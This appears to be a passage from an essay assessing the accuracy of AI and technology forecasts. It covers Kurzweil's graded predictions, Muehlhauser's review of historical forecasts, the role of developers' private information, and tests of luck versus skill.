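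Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning progress through steady work and money, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They argued that anyone who forecasts AI by extrapolating grind must first show that no new insight is necessary. The scaling measurements of 2017 to 2020 were partial evidence that none was needed, but Rometty and Zimmer had no comparable measurements for medicine or driving.

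In his 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser doubted that such collections of forecasts represent expert opinion. Of 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The compilers found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The belief that AI experts have always promised success in twenty years therefore rests on a small and unusual sample.

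He also concluded that the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, not human-level intelligence. Some were useful, including one that saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, while investment was still high, because they feared that investors expected too much.

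The sceptics of the 1960s did well in his review. He judged that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been largely right in 1965 about the weaknesses of AI's methods, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admitted that Dreyfus might not have convinced him at the time. Two readings by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also look good. In 1961 Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need machines whose individual components had no simple, describable job, as is true of neural networks. Two years later he wrote that simulated neural networks had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He was less accurate in expecting remarkable advances from rule-of-thumb programs over the same period.

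### Why graders disagree about Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, and estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 86%.

| Grader | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, from the 1990s onwards | 86% |
| Stuart Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009, from a 1999 book | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same book | 30% |
| Dan Luu, a software engineer | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

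The volunteers in Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) used a five-point scale from true to false, and "weakly true" counts as right in the table. Luu was much stricter in judging the list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for the 86% figure.

Graders disagree partly about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, although the second half was barely a prediction. Graders also have to decide whether a prediction counts as correct if the technology arrives two years late, and how many people must own something before it is "common".

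Even the method of combining grades changes how many predictions count as true. Another group of volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022) shows that only three count as true if the average grade must round to "true", but 14 do if "true" only has to be the most common grade.

A percentage also means little without a comparison. The researcher Holden Karnofsky, who takes a kinder view of futurists on his blog Cold Takes, concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good record. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, used his own record as a benchmark in a comment on Aaronson's admission of error. Norvig thought Kurzweil's method was often little more than assuming exponential growth in everything, but Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own, so he trusted them more.

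Accuracy also depended on the subject. Open Philanthropy describes a study by Richard Albright, who had eight experts judge 100 forecasts from a 1967 book about the year 2000. They rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Kurzweil applied one theory to every field. He was right that computing would keep improving exponentially for a long time, but wrong to assume that medicine would too. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the annual gain at the time at almost half a year, but Luu found it was about 0.2 years in the United States.

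### People with more than one reading

Several people who read an AI result correctly went on to make other dated statements:

| Person | Correct reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Image recognition would improve with faster chips and more data (2012) | AI would outperform radiologists within five or ten years (2016): wrong about the job |
| LeCun | AlexNet was a turning point (2012) | Text alone could not teach a model that objects move with a table (2022): wrong |
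| Sutskever | The same 2012 forecast as Hinton | Gains from larger pretraining had levelled off (2024): right, though they later resumed |
| Gwern | Larger language models were worth building (2020) | AI would generate video, but companies would not release their best chatbots (2022): half right |
| Kokotajlo | Chatbots, then models that reason for longer (2021) | *AI 2027* (2025): progress that year ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |

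These people are on the list because they read an earlier signal correctly, so their accuracy was likely to decline somewhat even if they had real skill. Their later records are mixed but clearly better than the 10% in the example of a thousand forecasters, although many of their predictions were less bold.

When those who had been right once were later wrong, it was usually about people and companies rather than the technology, as with Hinton's prediction about radiologists. LeCun is the clearest exception, because he was wrong about what a neural network could learn, the subject he knew best.

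### Private information

AI developers often see results months before anyone else, and should get less credit for predicting what they have already measured. When Sam Altman wrote in November 2024 that there was no wall, OpenAI was about five weeks from announcing o3. He was right, but he had probably seen evidence that his critics had not. OpenAI's scaling paper of January 2020 deserves more credit. Several of its researchers were also working on GPT-3, but they published their formula and measurements, so outsiders could make the same forecast and check it.

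But private information did not prevent the false alarms. IBM had Watson's test results, and Urmson and Musk had data from their own cars. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions about AI from the same data. Optimism also helps companies attract customers, investors and staff.

Outsiders can do well in other subjects too. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes a forecasting contest for American intelligence agencies in which teams of superforecasters did 30% better than CIA analysts with classified information. The organisers combined the superforecasters' answers, so the result doesn't compare individuals, but it suggests that having secret evidence does not make up for a lack of careful judgement.

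Success can also bring more success, because, as Denrell points out, a firm that has one lucky year starts the next with an advantage. Even if AlexNet's success was partly luck, it led to Hinton and his students joining Google, where it was easier to succeed again.

### The case against luck

The best way to test whether people were right by luck is to ask them new questions. Philip Tetlock, who led the superforecasting research, reported that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. Only the top 2% of forecasters qualified, so about 2% would have kept it if the ranking had been pure luck.

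Nobody has tested readers of AI results this way, but some of them worked from a theory that others could test. From 2012, researchers predicted that neural networks would keep improving with more compute and data. This prediction could have failed for speech, images, Go or language, but it held for all of them. These successes were partly linked because the same fall in the price of computing helped every field, so five correct predictions from this theory are weaker evidence than five in the table of skilled and unskilled forecasters.

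Precise predictions are less likely to come true by luck. Someone who guesses only that the next model will be better has perhaps an even chance of being right. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss was far more specific. If the loss could have taken 50 distinguishable values, a guess would have had a 2% chance of being right.

The theory was much less useful for predicting dates. Tesla also expected more data to improve its driving software, and the software did improve, but Musk had no curve he could use to predict when it would be safe without a driver.
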